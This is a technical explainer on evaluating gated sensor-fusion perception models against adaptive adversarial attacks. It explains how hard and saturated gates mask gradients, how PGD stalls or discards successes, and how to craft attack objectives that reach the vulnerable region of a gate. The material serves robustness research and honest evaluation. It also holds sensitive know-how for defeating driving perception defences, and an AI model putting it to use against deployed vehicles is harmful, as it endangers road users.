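# Adaptive attacks on gated sensor fusion, and robustness figures inflated by hard gates

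## Gated fusion and the attacker it is meant to stop

Sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor into a single account of the surroundings. Self-driving cars, mobile robots and drone trackers rely on it because every sensor has weaknesses. A camera captures colour and texture in fine detail but does not measure distance. LiDAR times reflected laser pulses to produce a cloud of accurately positioned points, which becomes sparser with distance. Radar returns far fewer points, but it measures range and speed directly and works better in darkness and fog. A perception model uses the combined data for tasks such as 3D object detection, which means placing a box around every nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian.

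Gated fusion adds a gate to such a model. The gate sets how much weight each sensor stream gets for a given input, so that a stream full of snow or noise counts for little. Designers have built gates mostly to handle bad weather and broken sensors. A gate that shuts out a corrupted stream may also protect against attackers, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### From sensor streams to a fused feature

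The model first passes each stream through its own neural network, an encoder, which turns raw pixels or points into an array of numbers called a feature. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stages at which the streams can be combined. Early fusion joins raw inputs or low-level features, mid-level fusion encodes each sensor separately and then merges the features, and late fusion keeps the sensors apart until close to the output. Gates usually work at the middle stage. Many driving models lay the features out on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the road from above, so that the camera and LiDAR features in one cell describe the same patch of ground.

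Merging features the same way for every input works until a sensor fails. In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on driving scenes with every LiDAR point removed but the cameras working normally. One version of BEVFusion, a well-known camera-LiDAR model, dropped from 68.5 to 0.2 in mean average precision (mAP), the usual detection score, which runs from 0 to 100.

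*On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) analyses a linear fusion model that can waste a healthy sensor. The target depends on something only sensor 1 records, something only sensor 2 records, and something both record. Any split of the weight on the shared part gives perfect predictions on clean data if the two weights add up to the right total, so training on clean data does not favour any particular split. If training happens to put nearly all of that weight on sensor 2, an error in sensor 2's copy of the shared information passes almost undiminished into the output, even though sensor 1 has a correct copy. Adding noise to both sensors at once during training produces an even split, but that generally does not minimise the worst single-sensor error.

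A gate makes the weights depend on the input. Write $x$ for the whole input, $e_i(x)$ for the feature from sensor $i$, and $w_i(x)$ for the weight the gate gives it. The fused feature is

$$z = \sum_i w_i(x)\, e_i(x),$$

and the rest of the network turns $z into detections. Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*, describe the attraction in just these terms: give a failing sensor a weight of zero and its interference disappears, which is hard to arrange in a network without a gate. They also found that learned weights can be unstable and fail to track which sensor matters. In some cases an existing gated network, NetGated, did worse than a network with no gate at all.

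### Soft gates and hard gates

In a soft gate, the weights vary continuously with the input. A small network computes a score $a_i$ for each sensor stream, and a standard function such as softmax converts the scores into weights. Softmax sets $w_i = \exp(a_i)/\sum_j \exp(a_j)$, so the weights are positive and add up to one, and raising one sensor's score lowers the other sensors' weights. For two sensors with scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. *MMSense* (2025), a wireless-sensing model, weighs image, radar and LiDAR features this way.

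The sigmoid function, $w_i = 1/(1+\exp(-a_i))$, converts each score to a weight separately, so two good sensors can both have weights near one. An early example for camera and LiDAR is the gate in *Robust Deep Multi-modal Learning Based on Gated Information Fusion Network* (Kim, Koh and colleagues, 2018). It uses the features of both sensors to compute a weight for each position, so it can reduce the weights in one corner of an image without changing the rest.

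Neither function ever reaches exactly zero, so a corrupted feature can still affect the sum. If it is ten times its normal size and has a weight of 0.12, it adds more than a normal feature at full weight. Some designs deliberately set a minimum weight. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) estimates the reliability $R$ of each region of the camera image, between 0 and 1, and by default multiplies the camera feature by $0.2 + 0.8R$. A region with zero reliability therefore still contributes a fifth of its feature.

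A gate's weight may also limit a sensor's influence less than the name "gate" suggests. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, use a sigmoid router to mix two versions of the camera feature, one of which depends on LiDAR for its geometry. They state that the mixing weight is neither a calibrated estimate of LiDAR reliability nor an upper bound on LiDAR's influence. Raw LiDAR features enter the model again later through a second gate, so a low router weight does not prove that the model has excluded LiDAR.

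A hard gate either keeps a stream or drops it entirely. One common rule sets a sensor's weight to zero if its reliability score falls below a threshold. *PRAM-R* (2026), a driving framework, keeps the sensors that pass such a threshold and divides the weight among them in proportion to their scores. The other common rule, top-k, keeps the $k$ streams with the highest scores. MoME, the detector that Park and colleagues propose as a remedy for the BEVFusion collapse, uses top-k with $k=1$. It has three decoders, which use only the camera, only LiDAR, or both. For each candidate object, the gate computes a probability for each decoder and sends the candidate to the one with the highest.

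A hard gate's state can also depend on earlier frames. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) describes such gates for drone detection. One version excludes an unreliable sensor for a fixed number of time steps. Another closes only after uncertainty exceeds an upper threshold for several consecutive frames, and reopens once it falls below a lower one. The gap between the thresholds keeps the gate from rapidly opening and closing. Because the gate depends on earlier frames, a test on isolated frames exercises only part of the defence.

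### Why a gate built for faults is untested against an attacker

There are good reasons to use a gate. *ReSPEC* (2026) describes a line of work on gates and selection rules that suppress or switch off unreliable sensors, some of it under limits on computing resources. *FusionSense* (2026) notes that conditions such as low light, glare and fog can spoil one sensor stream and leave others intact. It also lists LiDAR spoofing, in which an attacker feeds false returns to the scanner. When Park, Jeong and Yoon added a camera to existing LiDAR-radar detectors without a reliability gate, accuracy in adverse weather either barely improved or fell.

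Gates help against faults. Kim and colleagues compared their model with a copy whose gate weights were fixed at one. When black boxes covered parts of the camera image, average precision on cars of moderate difficulty was 88.1 with the gate and 78.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues combined gating, special training and a camera pathway that does not need LiDAR. With LiDAR missing entirely, this combination raised detectors from 0.0 mAP to as much as 34.7.

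The designers behind such results use similar training. They corrupt one sensor in some simple way and let the gate adjust. Kim and colleagues blanked the input, covered objects with black boxes, over-lit a patch of the image or added random noise. The MoME team dropped the camera in a third of cases and LiDAR in another third, while Zhang and colleagues dropped each in a quarter of cases. The test sets add simulated failures and weather, such as mud on the lens, a narrowed LiDAR field of view, snow or sun glare.

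Nobody chose these corruptions by looking at the model, and some, such as an empty point cloud, are obvious faults. An attacker can look for a change that ruins the detection while the stream still scores as reliable. The attacker can often influence that score directly, because the gate computes it from the stream under attack. After training, the RAF estimator uses only camera features, while the router in Zhang, Wang and Zuo's design uses LiDAR statistics. An attacker who controls the camera in the first case, or the LiDAR in the second, therefore controls all of the gate's input.

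More random testing will not show how well a system withstands an attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it, but an attacker searches for failures deliberately. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that earlier work on single-sensor robustness had tested corruptions such as blur and dropout, not worst-case changes. They trained their own gated model to pick out the stream that disagrees with the rest.

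### The single-source attack

Testing a gate against an attacker requires a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The natural threat model for gated fusion is the single-source attack, in which the attacker may alter one sensor stream, within a stated budget, but not the others. This model suits the defence because a gate can only help if some stream remains reliable. It is also physically plausible, because separate devices seldom fail together and tampering with a camera does not affect the radar.

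Yang and colleagues write the attack as a maximisation. Let $f$ be the complete model, gate included, $y$ the correct answer, and $L$ the task loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to stream $i$ and leaves the remaining streams $x_{-i}$ as they were:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x_i + \delta,\; x_{-i}),\; y\big).$$

The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. A common norm is the largest change to any single value. In Yang and colleagues' object-detection tests, the budget was 16/256, so no pixel could change by more than about a sixteenth of its range. They applied the same budget to LiDAR, which their model receives as a depth image. Raw points need a different measure because an attacker might add or delete them. For example, Zhou and colleagues measure the strength of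 two of their radar attacks by the percentage of points each attack injects or removes.

A robustness claim means little unless it states the attack budget and which sensor stream was attacked. A model may withstand an attack on its radar input but fail under the same attack on its camera input, so an evaluator has to run the maximisation separately for each stream the defence is claimed to protect.

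### Searching for the worst input

Nobody can usually solve this maximisation exactly for a network of realistic size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. The gradient of the loss tells the evaluator, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. PGD moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

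$$x_i^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_i^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the input back within the budget. A single-source attack changes only stream $i$. Evaluators often restart the search from many random points within the budget, because any one start may lead to a poor result. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, which is their main reason for trusting the method. Their networks were ordinary image classifiers, with no gate to switch an input stream on or off.

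How much the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its architecture, its weights and, if the model is gated, the gate's rule and thresholds. A black-box attacker lacks these internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. A model that truly resists an attacker with full access also resists one with less, but a model that resists a black-box attacker may still fail against a white-box one.

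To design an adaptive attack, the evaluator uses full knowledge of a defence to work out how it might fail, then builds the search around that weakness. White-box access alone is not enough, since running PGD with its usual settings on a gated model uses the model's weights but ignores the gate. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) takes thirteen published defences, identifies possible weak points from each paper, and develops attacks that target them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applies the same advice to language models and argues that a defence evaluated only on a fixed set of attacks should not count as robust.

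The result of this work is usually a single percentage called robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still handles correctly under a given attack. If an attack defeats 40 inputs out of 100, robust accuracy under that attack is 60%. This is only an upper bound on the true figure, which is the robust accuracy under the best possible attack within the budget. The true figure could be 60% or 5%, because an attack the evaluator didn't try might defeat many of the remaining 60 inputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can work.

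A search for adversarial inputs can fail because of gradient masking, where the defence's gradients do not point towards the adversarial inputs that exist. PGD then stalls and robust accuracy stays high, although the model is no harder to fool than before.

### A model with two sensors and one car

In a toy model, a camera and a radar look at the same stretch of road, and each produces a score for the statement "car ahead". There is a car, and both scores are +1. The model combines them into a fused score $s$ and reports the car whenever $s$ is positive.

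The attacker controls only the camera and wants the car to vanish from the output. Within the budget, the attacker can lower the camera score by any amount $d$ from 0 to 4, which leaves it at $1-d$. The radar score stays at 1. With equal weights of one half, the fused score is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-d) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = 1 - \tfrac{d}{2}.$$

Without an attack, $s = 1$ and the model reports the car. At full strength, $d = 4$, the camera score is −3, the fused score is −1, and the model misses the car. The radar score is still correct, but the camera score outweighs it in the average.

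Now the designer adds a hard gate that drops the camera whenever the two scores differ by more than 2.6, so the fused score depends on the radar alone. The threshold allows for ordinary disagreement, because a gate that dropped the camera over every small difference would discard useful camera data in mild glare. The gate always drops the camera because the camera is the stream at risk under the threat model. A disagreement between two sensors is not enough to determine which one is wrong.

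On clean input, the scores agree, the gate stays open, and $s$ is still 1. When the attacker uses the whole budget, the scores differ by 4, the gate removes the camera, and $s$ is again 1, so the model reports the car. The attack that defeated the plain average no longer changes the output.

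## How a hard gate hides the gradient from an attack

The hard gate in the toy model stops the full-strength attack, but some weaker attacks still succeed. The fused score reaches zero at $d = 2$, but the gate drops the camera only when $d$ exceeds 2.6. Any $d$ from 2 to 2.6, which is well within the attacker's budget, therefore removes the car from the output.

PGD searches for adversarial inputs by following the gradient, which a hard gate can cut off. An evaluator should therefore start by tracing the gradient from the task loss back to the attacked stream and noting every place where it stops.

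### Why the derivative is zero

Machine-learning software computes gradients by backpropagation. It records the operations that led from the input to the loss, then works backwards through the record, multiplying the derivatives of successive steps. Suppose the attacker changes only stream $i$. The fused feature is $z = \sum_j w_j e_j$, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i} = \underbrace{w_i\,\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial x_i}}_{\text{feature term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j e_j\,\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial x_i}}_{\text{gate term}}.$$

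The feature term covers the change in the attacked stream's feature while the weights stay fixed, and the gate term covers the change in the weights. An attacker can corrupt the feature, influence the gate, or do both, so a complete attack needs both terms.

A hard gate sets $w_i = 1$ when a reliability score $r_i(x)$ is at least $\tau$ and $w_i = 0$ when it is lower. The derivative of $w_i$ does not exist at $r_i = \tau$, but inputs almost never land exactly there. Everywhere else the derivative is zero, so the gate term disappears. If the gate has dropped the stream, then $w_i = 0$ and the feature term disappears as well, so the attack receives a gradient of exactly zero for every pixel.

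The loss still depends on the gate's choice. In the toy model, the fused score is −0.3 at $d = 2.6$ and 1 when $d$ is slightly larger. Backpropagation treats the gate's choice as fixed and differentiates only the branch that ran, so the jump of 1.3 between branches contributes nothing to the gradient.

Much of the mathematics of hard selection comes from mixture-of-experts models, large networks that send each input to a few of many sub-networks called experts. In *ProbMoE*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) write the output of a top-k gate as a sum over all the sets of experts it could keep, with each set's output multiplied by an indicator that is 1 for the chosen set and 0 for the rest. The derivative has one part for the chosen experts' weighted output and another for the indicator. The indicator is piecewise constant, and conventional training omits its part of the derivative.

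*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for gates whose scores are linear in the input, the jumps that occur when the indicator changes all lie on the boundaries between regions with a constant choice of experts. Although these boundaries have no volume, the zone around them does, so inputs can fall close to them. The paper also proves that an input drifting at random will eventually hit a boundary, and that the first one it hits is almost surely a tie between a single kept expert and a single dropped one. An attack does not drift at random, but the result makes the swap between the weakest kept stream and the strongest dropped one a sensible place for an evaluator to look first.

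### PGD on the toy model

Suppose we run PGD on the hard-gated toy model to lower $s$, starting from the clean input. While the gate is open, following the gradient always increases $d$, so each iteration adds one full step to $d$.

| Step size | Values of $d$ | Fused score $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7, 2.7, … | 1, 0.55, 0.1, 1, 1, … |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.0, … | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25, 1, 1, … |

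With a step of 0.9, the attack jumps from 1.8 to 2.7 and skips the vulnerable interval. At 2.7 the gate is shut and the gradient is zero, so PGD stays there. The final score is 1, the same as on clean input, and the evaluator records the model as robust.

Lowering the gate's threshold from 2.6 to 1.9 makes the model robust, because the worst the attacker can then do is $d = 1.9$, where $s = 0.05$ and the model still reports the car. PGD with a step of 0.9 visits the same points and gets the same scores as it did with the threshold at 2.6, so a stalled attack doesn't show whether the gate works.

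The step of 0.5 does better, making the car vanish at $d = 2.0$ and again at $d = 2.5$, where $s = -0.25$. PGD then takes one more step, to $d = 3.0$, and gets stuck there. An attack that returns the best point it visited reports the success at $d = 2.5$, but one that returns its last point reports $d = 3.0$, so the evaluator counts the model as robust.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found this bug, which they call silent success, in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, in the versions they examined. When they repeated the original evaluation of a defence that randomly transforms its input images, the attack had found an adversarial input and then discarded it on 33% of the test images. A few lines of code wrapped around the attack can fix the bug by keeping track of the best point so far.

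If the evaluator picks the starting $d$ uniformly at random between 0 and 4, 35% of starts fall above 2.6, where the gradient is zero, and never move. The others climb until they cross 2.6 and then stick. Given enough steps, an attack that returns its last point therefore reports failure from every start, no matter how many restarts the evaluator runs. The final losses are also identical. Mądry and colleagues took close agreement between restarts as a sign that PGD was working on their ungated classifiers, but here the losses agree because every run has stalled.

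The toy attack works once it keeps the best point it visits. With a step of 0.9, about 45% of random starts pass through the vulnerable interval, so ten restarts almost always find it. A real camera image has hundreds of thousands of values instead of one, and the vulnerable region may be a far smaller share of what the budget allows, in which case restarts alone are unlikely to find it.

### Top-k gates with soft weights

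Many top-k gates give the kept streams graded weights, which lets part of the gradient through. The usual method comes from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017). It replaces every score outside the top $k$ with minus infinity and then applies softmax, so the dropped streams get a weight of exactly zero and the weights of the kept streams sum to one.

Suppose three streams have scores of 2, 1 and 0.5, and the gate keeps the top two, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The derivative of the larger weight with respect to its own score is about 0.20, so an attack can use the gradient to shift weight between the kept streams. The derivative with respect to the third score is zero, so the gradient gives no sign that raising this score by slightly more than 0.5 would replace the second stream with the third.

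Some gates apply softmax to all the scores before discarding any, as in Zhao and colleagues' formulation. The three weights start at about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and the gate then deletes the last. The third score still appears in the denominator of the other two weights, so it receives a gradient, and raising it lowers the top weight at a rate of about 0.09. This gradient is correct for the current branch, but it can't be used to predict what happens when the third stream enters. An evaluator who checks only that the gradient is non-zero would wrongly conclude that the gate is fully exposed to the attack.

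The order of softmax and selection matters most when $k = 1$. If softmax comes after selection, the single kept stream always has a weight of 1, so the gate passes no gradient. Shazeer and colleagues note that the gate values have non-zero derivatives if $k$ is greater than one. *Switch Transformers* (2021) keeps the gradient with only one expert because it applies softmax first and multiplies the expert's output by the resulting probability, which still varies with the input. For a fusion model that sends each candidate object to a single decoder, as MoME does, the evaluator needs to check in the code whether the gate's probability multiplies the decoder's output or only picks the decoder.

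Whether a dropped stream gets a gradient also depends on which streams feed the gate. If each score depends only on its own stream, a dropped stream gets no gradient under Shazeer and colleagues' method. But if one network computes all the scores from all the streams, changing a dropped camera stream can still alter the LiDAR and radar weights, which gives the attack a gradient to follow.

Shazeer and colleagues noticed the jumps that this kind of gate creates and called them "theoretically scary discontinuities", but had not found them to be a problem in practice. They were training language models, where inputs near a boundary are a small part of the data. An attacker, however, can steer inputs towards a boundary.

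### Soft gates that lose their gradient to rounding

A soft gate's gradient is mathematically nonzero everywhere, but rounding can make it zero. If two streams' scores differ by $m$, the leading stream's weight is $w = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the derivative of $w$ with respect to that stream's score is $w(1-w)$. When $m$ is large enough, the computer rounds $w$ to 1, so the computed derivative is 0.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the cliff at a margin of about 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in deep learning, 16.6 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. A confident gate could easily produce a margin of 5.5, which leaves the weaker stream with 0.4% of the weight. The gradients for the trailing scores stay nonzero at much larger margins, up to about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the exponential underflows (becomes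 too small for the format to represent). PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient moves the attack as long as it isn't zero.

The same thing can happen in the task loss, at the other end of the model. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces many overestimates of robustness to rounding and underflow in cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a classifier until its final softmax saturates, is a clear case. Pintor and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 95% with the original attack, and 1% once the attack used the softmax's input scores instead of its output probabilities.

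*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports the same effect in many conventionally trained classifiers. For a simple image classifier trained without regularisation, correcting it lowered the measured accuracy by 8.71% under a one-step attack and by 0.87% under PGD. An evaluator who finds a zero gradient in a gated model should therefore rule out the loss as the cause before attributing it to the gate. An operation with no mathematical effect can also be the cause. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence whose last operation was $\log(\exp(y))$, which equals $y$ but made the gradients unstable, and breaks the defence by removing that operation.

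### Gradients that the code removes

Programmers can block a gradient deliberately, sometimes for good reason. In PyTorch, a deep-learning library, calling `detach()` on a value keeps the number but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. Yu and colleagues' own attack divides the class scores by the gap between the top two to keep rounding errors small, and it uses `detach()` to treat that gap as a constant.

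In a gate, detaching the weights removes the gate term and leaves the feature term. The gradient is then non-zero but may point the wrong way. To see how, replace the toy model's hard gate with a soft one that gives the camera a weight of

$$w(d) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(2.6-d)}}$$

and gives the radar the rest, so that $s = 1 - w(d)\,d$. The camera's weight is close to one half for small $d$ and fades out around 2.6. At $d = 2.5$ the true derivative of $s$ is about +2.1, because pushing harder mostly makes the gate shut. An attacker who wants a lower score should back off. With $w$ detached, the computed derivative is −0.37, which recommends pushing harder.

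With steps of 0.1 and the full gradient, PGD settles between $d = 2.2$ and 2.3, where $s$ is slightly below zero and the car is no longer detected. With detached weights, PGD passes through this region and continues to $d = 4$, where the camera has almost no weight and $s$ is back to 1. The attack fails as it did against the hard gate, even though this model has no jump anywhere.

A gate may also rely on numbers that the software computes outside the recorded operations. For example, a separate script might count the LiDAR returns in each region and pass the counts to the gate. An attacker who adds or removes points changes these counts, but backpropagation has no path from the gate to the points.

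A missing gradient path through the gate is sometimes correct. *EcoFusion* (2022), a design that saves energy by choosing which sensors to use, includes a version called knowledge gating, which bases that choice on outside information such as weather reports, GPS location and time of day. If the attacker can alter only the camera image, the gate's choice does not depend on the attack, so the gate term should be zero. The evaluator can check this by varying the attacked stream and seeing whether the gate's output ever changes.

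Hard gates often save computation by not running the parts they drop. Shazeer and colleagues do not compute an expert whose weight is zero, so it has no output to differentiate. *HydraFusion* (2022) applies this idea to driving, with a gate that picks the top $k$ of seven sub-networks, four that use a single sensor and three that combine sensors early. With $k = 2$, each run uses one of 21 possible pairs. The learned gates heavily favoured radar and LiDAR, so a camera attack would often start on an input where the gate had already left the camera out. If the selection carried no gradient, PGD would then stall at the first step.

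Training code can also hide the problem by supplying an artificial gradient. To let the gate learn, developers sometimes use a straight-through estimator, which makes a hard choice on the forward pass but treats it as smooth on the backward pass. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) contrasts ordinary backpropagation, which reaches only the selected experts' routing weights, with the straight-through version, which reaches all of them. An attack run on straight-through code therefore receives a non-zero gradient through a hard gate, but the designer chose that gradient to help training, and it may or may not lead to adversarial inputs.

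By contrast, *Divided We Fall* (2025) evaluates a soft-gated mixture-of-experts defence by differentiating through all the experts, the gating network and the final loss. Its robust accuracy fell steadily as the attacks grew stronger, as expected if the gradients were useful. This approach suits a soft gate but does not help when one of the derivatives is zero.

### The 2018 taxonomy

Athalye and colleagues gave this family of failures its standard names. They use "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, and they divide it into three types:

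- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because an operation is non-differentiable or numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary between runs because the defence uses randomness at test time.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, usually because the computation is very deep.

Hard gates shatter gradients. A saturated softmax also counts as shattering because its gradient vanishes through rounding, not depth. Gates can also produce the other types. Shazeer and colleagues add random noise to the scores before choosing the top $k$, which would make the gradients stochastic if the noise stayed on during a test. A gate that carries its state across many video frames creates a long chain of computation in which gradients could vanish.

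Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, to find out how common the problem was. All nine claimed white-box robustness but offered no mathematical guarantee of it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, within the budgets specified in the defences' own papers.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, most closely resembles a threshold gate. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones showing which thresholds the brightness exceeds. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its designers reported 50% accuracy under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a smooth ramp when computing gradients and reduced accuracy to 0% with the same attack budget. When the designers added adversarial training, which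 trains a model on attacked inputs, they reported 80%, but the new attack reduced that to 30%. A model with adversarial training alone kept 47%, so the thresholds had made the model less robust while making it appear more robust.

The nine defences came from one conference and protected image classifiers, not fusion models, so the seven-in-nine figure can't tell us how many gated-fusion results are inflated. It does show that expert reviewers can miss the problem, and they have missed it since. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines Sabre, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them and was accepted at a top security conference. One release of its code rounded each input value to one of eight levels. This made the gradient zero everywhere, so PGD made no progress and the model appeared to be 90% robust on CIFAR-10. Carlini switched the rounding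 off while searching for adversarial examples, switched it back on for the final test, and measured 0% robustness.

An earlier release of Sabre used a custom rounding function written to be differentiable. Its slope was negative almost everywhere, although rounding should never decrease as its input increases. PGD had a gradient at every step, but the gradient led it away from adversarial inputs.

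## Attacking the gate and the task together

With a soft gate, the evaluator can differentiate the whole model, so an attack can use both the feature term and the gate term of the product rule. An attack that omits the gate term can fail even on a model with no jumps, as happened in the toy model with detached weights.

### What the gate term adds

For a softmax gate, the gate term has a simple form. If $a_k$ is the score of stream $k$, differentiating the softmax gives

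$$\sum_j e_j \frac{\partial w_j}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k w_k\,(e_k - z)\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each stream's share of the gate term depends on $e_k - z$, the difference between its feature and the fused feature. Moving weight between two streams with identical features doesn't change the fused feature. The gate term is therefore small when the features are alike, and it can grow as the attack drives one of them away from the rest.

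The soft-gated toy model follows this pattern. Its two features, the camera and radar scores, agree on clean input and diverge as $d$ grows. The table lists the two terms of the derivative of the fused score $s$.

| $d$ | Feature term | Gate term | Fused score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | −0.50 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2.3 | −0.48 | +0.52 | −0.10 |
| 2.5 | −0.37 | +2.46 | 0.09 |

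Up to $d = 2$, freezing the gate barely weakens the attack. The gate and feature terms cancel just below $d = 2.3$, where $s$ is lowest, and by $d = 2.5$ the gate term is more than six times the size of the feature term and has the opposite sign. To test whether the gate's gradient matters, an evaluator should compare the attack with and without the gate frozen on partly attacked inputs, because a comparison on clean inputs can miss the difference.

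Attacking one sensor's own network also leaves out the gate term. Suppose the camera encoder has its own detection head, and the evaluator attacks that head and feeds the result to the fusion model. In the hard-gated toy model, this attack chooses $d = 4$, where the camera score is −3 but the gate drops the camera. The attack would do more damage to the model at $d = 2.5$, where the camera score is only −1.5 but the gate stays open and the model misses the car.

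### Three ways to write the objective

The most direct objective is the task loss of the complete model, including the gate. In the hard-gated toy model, the attacker minimises $s$, which reaches its lowest value of −0.3 at $d = 2.6$, the last point at which the gate is open. The search is difficult because a hard gate contributes no gradient.

A common alternative adds a term for the gate. With the gate held open, the fused score is $1 - d/2$, so $d/2$ measures the damage to the task. The evaluator subtracts a penalty for exceeding the gate's threshold, with a weight $\lambda$:

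$$\max_{0 \le d \le 4}\; \frac{d}{2} - \lambda \max(0,\, d - 2.6).$$

Below $d = 2.6$, the penalty is zero and the objective rises at a rate of 0.5. Above 2.6, it changes at a rate of $0.5 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is less than 0.5, the objective keeps rising and the best point is $d = 4$, where the gate is shut and $s = 1$. If $\lambda$ is greater than 0.5, the best point is $d = 2.6$, where $s = -0.3$.

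The third option is to maximise the task loss under the constraint that the gate stays open. Here that means maximising $d/2$ with $d \le 2.6$, which gives the right answer with no need to choose a weight.

| What the attacker maximises | Best $d$ | Fused score there |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the camera's own score | 4 | 1 |
| Task loss of the complete model | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| $d/2 - 0.4\max(0, d-2.6)$ | 4 | 1 |
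| $d/2 - 0.6\max(0, d-2.6)$ | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| $d/2$ subject to $d \le 2.6$ | 2.6 | −0.3 |

The shape of the penalty matters as well as its weight. Suppose the evaluator penalises all disagreement between the sensors and maximises $d/2 - \lambda d$. The slope is now constant, so the best point is $d = 4$ for any $\lambda$ below 0.5 and $d = 0$ for any $\lambda$ above it. The model reports the car at both points. No value of $\lambda$ restricts the optimum to the vulnerable interval, because the penalty keeps falling as disagreement shrinks, even once the gate is open.

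Even the good solutions lie exactly on the threshold, where a small overshoot closes the gate. Starting the penalty at 2.5 leaves a margin and makes the result only slightly worse. The best point moves to $d = 2.5$, where $s$ is −0.25 instead of −0.3.

### Consistent losses

With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalised objective is 1.44 at $d = 4$ and 1.30 at $d = 2.6$, which ranks an attack that fails above one that succeeds. A perfect optimiser would therefore return the failed attack, and more iterations and restarts would only make that outcome more certain. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* calls this kind of loss inconsistent, and treats inconsistency as a deeper problem than difficulty of optimisation.

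The two faults need different fixes, and an evaluator can tell them apart with a single successful input, perhaps from another attack. If the objective's value is lower for that input than for the attack's failed result, the objective is wrong, and if it is higher, the search has failed.

The same paper advises evaluators to attack the whole defence, or a function close to it, and to add loss terms only when necessary. In the toy model, the task loss of the complete model has no $\lambda$ to set wrongly, and it does not fix in advance which way the attack should push the gate. The penalty above assumes that the attacker needs the gate to keep the camera, but if the radar alone would have missed the car, getting the camera dropped is a successful attack. If the gate computes its scores from all the streams, an attacker who controls the camera might also do best by getting the LiDAR dropped.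 A penalty that always favours an open camera gate steers the search away from both attacks.

Almost all of the thirteen defences in the paper came with adaptive attacks by their own designers, but stronger attacks defeated or weakened every one. One defence resembles a gate that selects a branch. A standard classifier picks a class, and a detector trained for that class then accepts or rejects the image. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. That detector could belong to a different class from the one the classifier had picked, in which case it did not affect the result. The replacement attack chooses a wrong class in advance, attacks the classifier until it predicts that class, and then attacks that class's detector. It repeats this for every wrong class and keeps the best result. With the detector set to reject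 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

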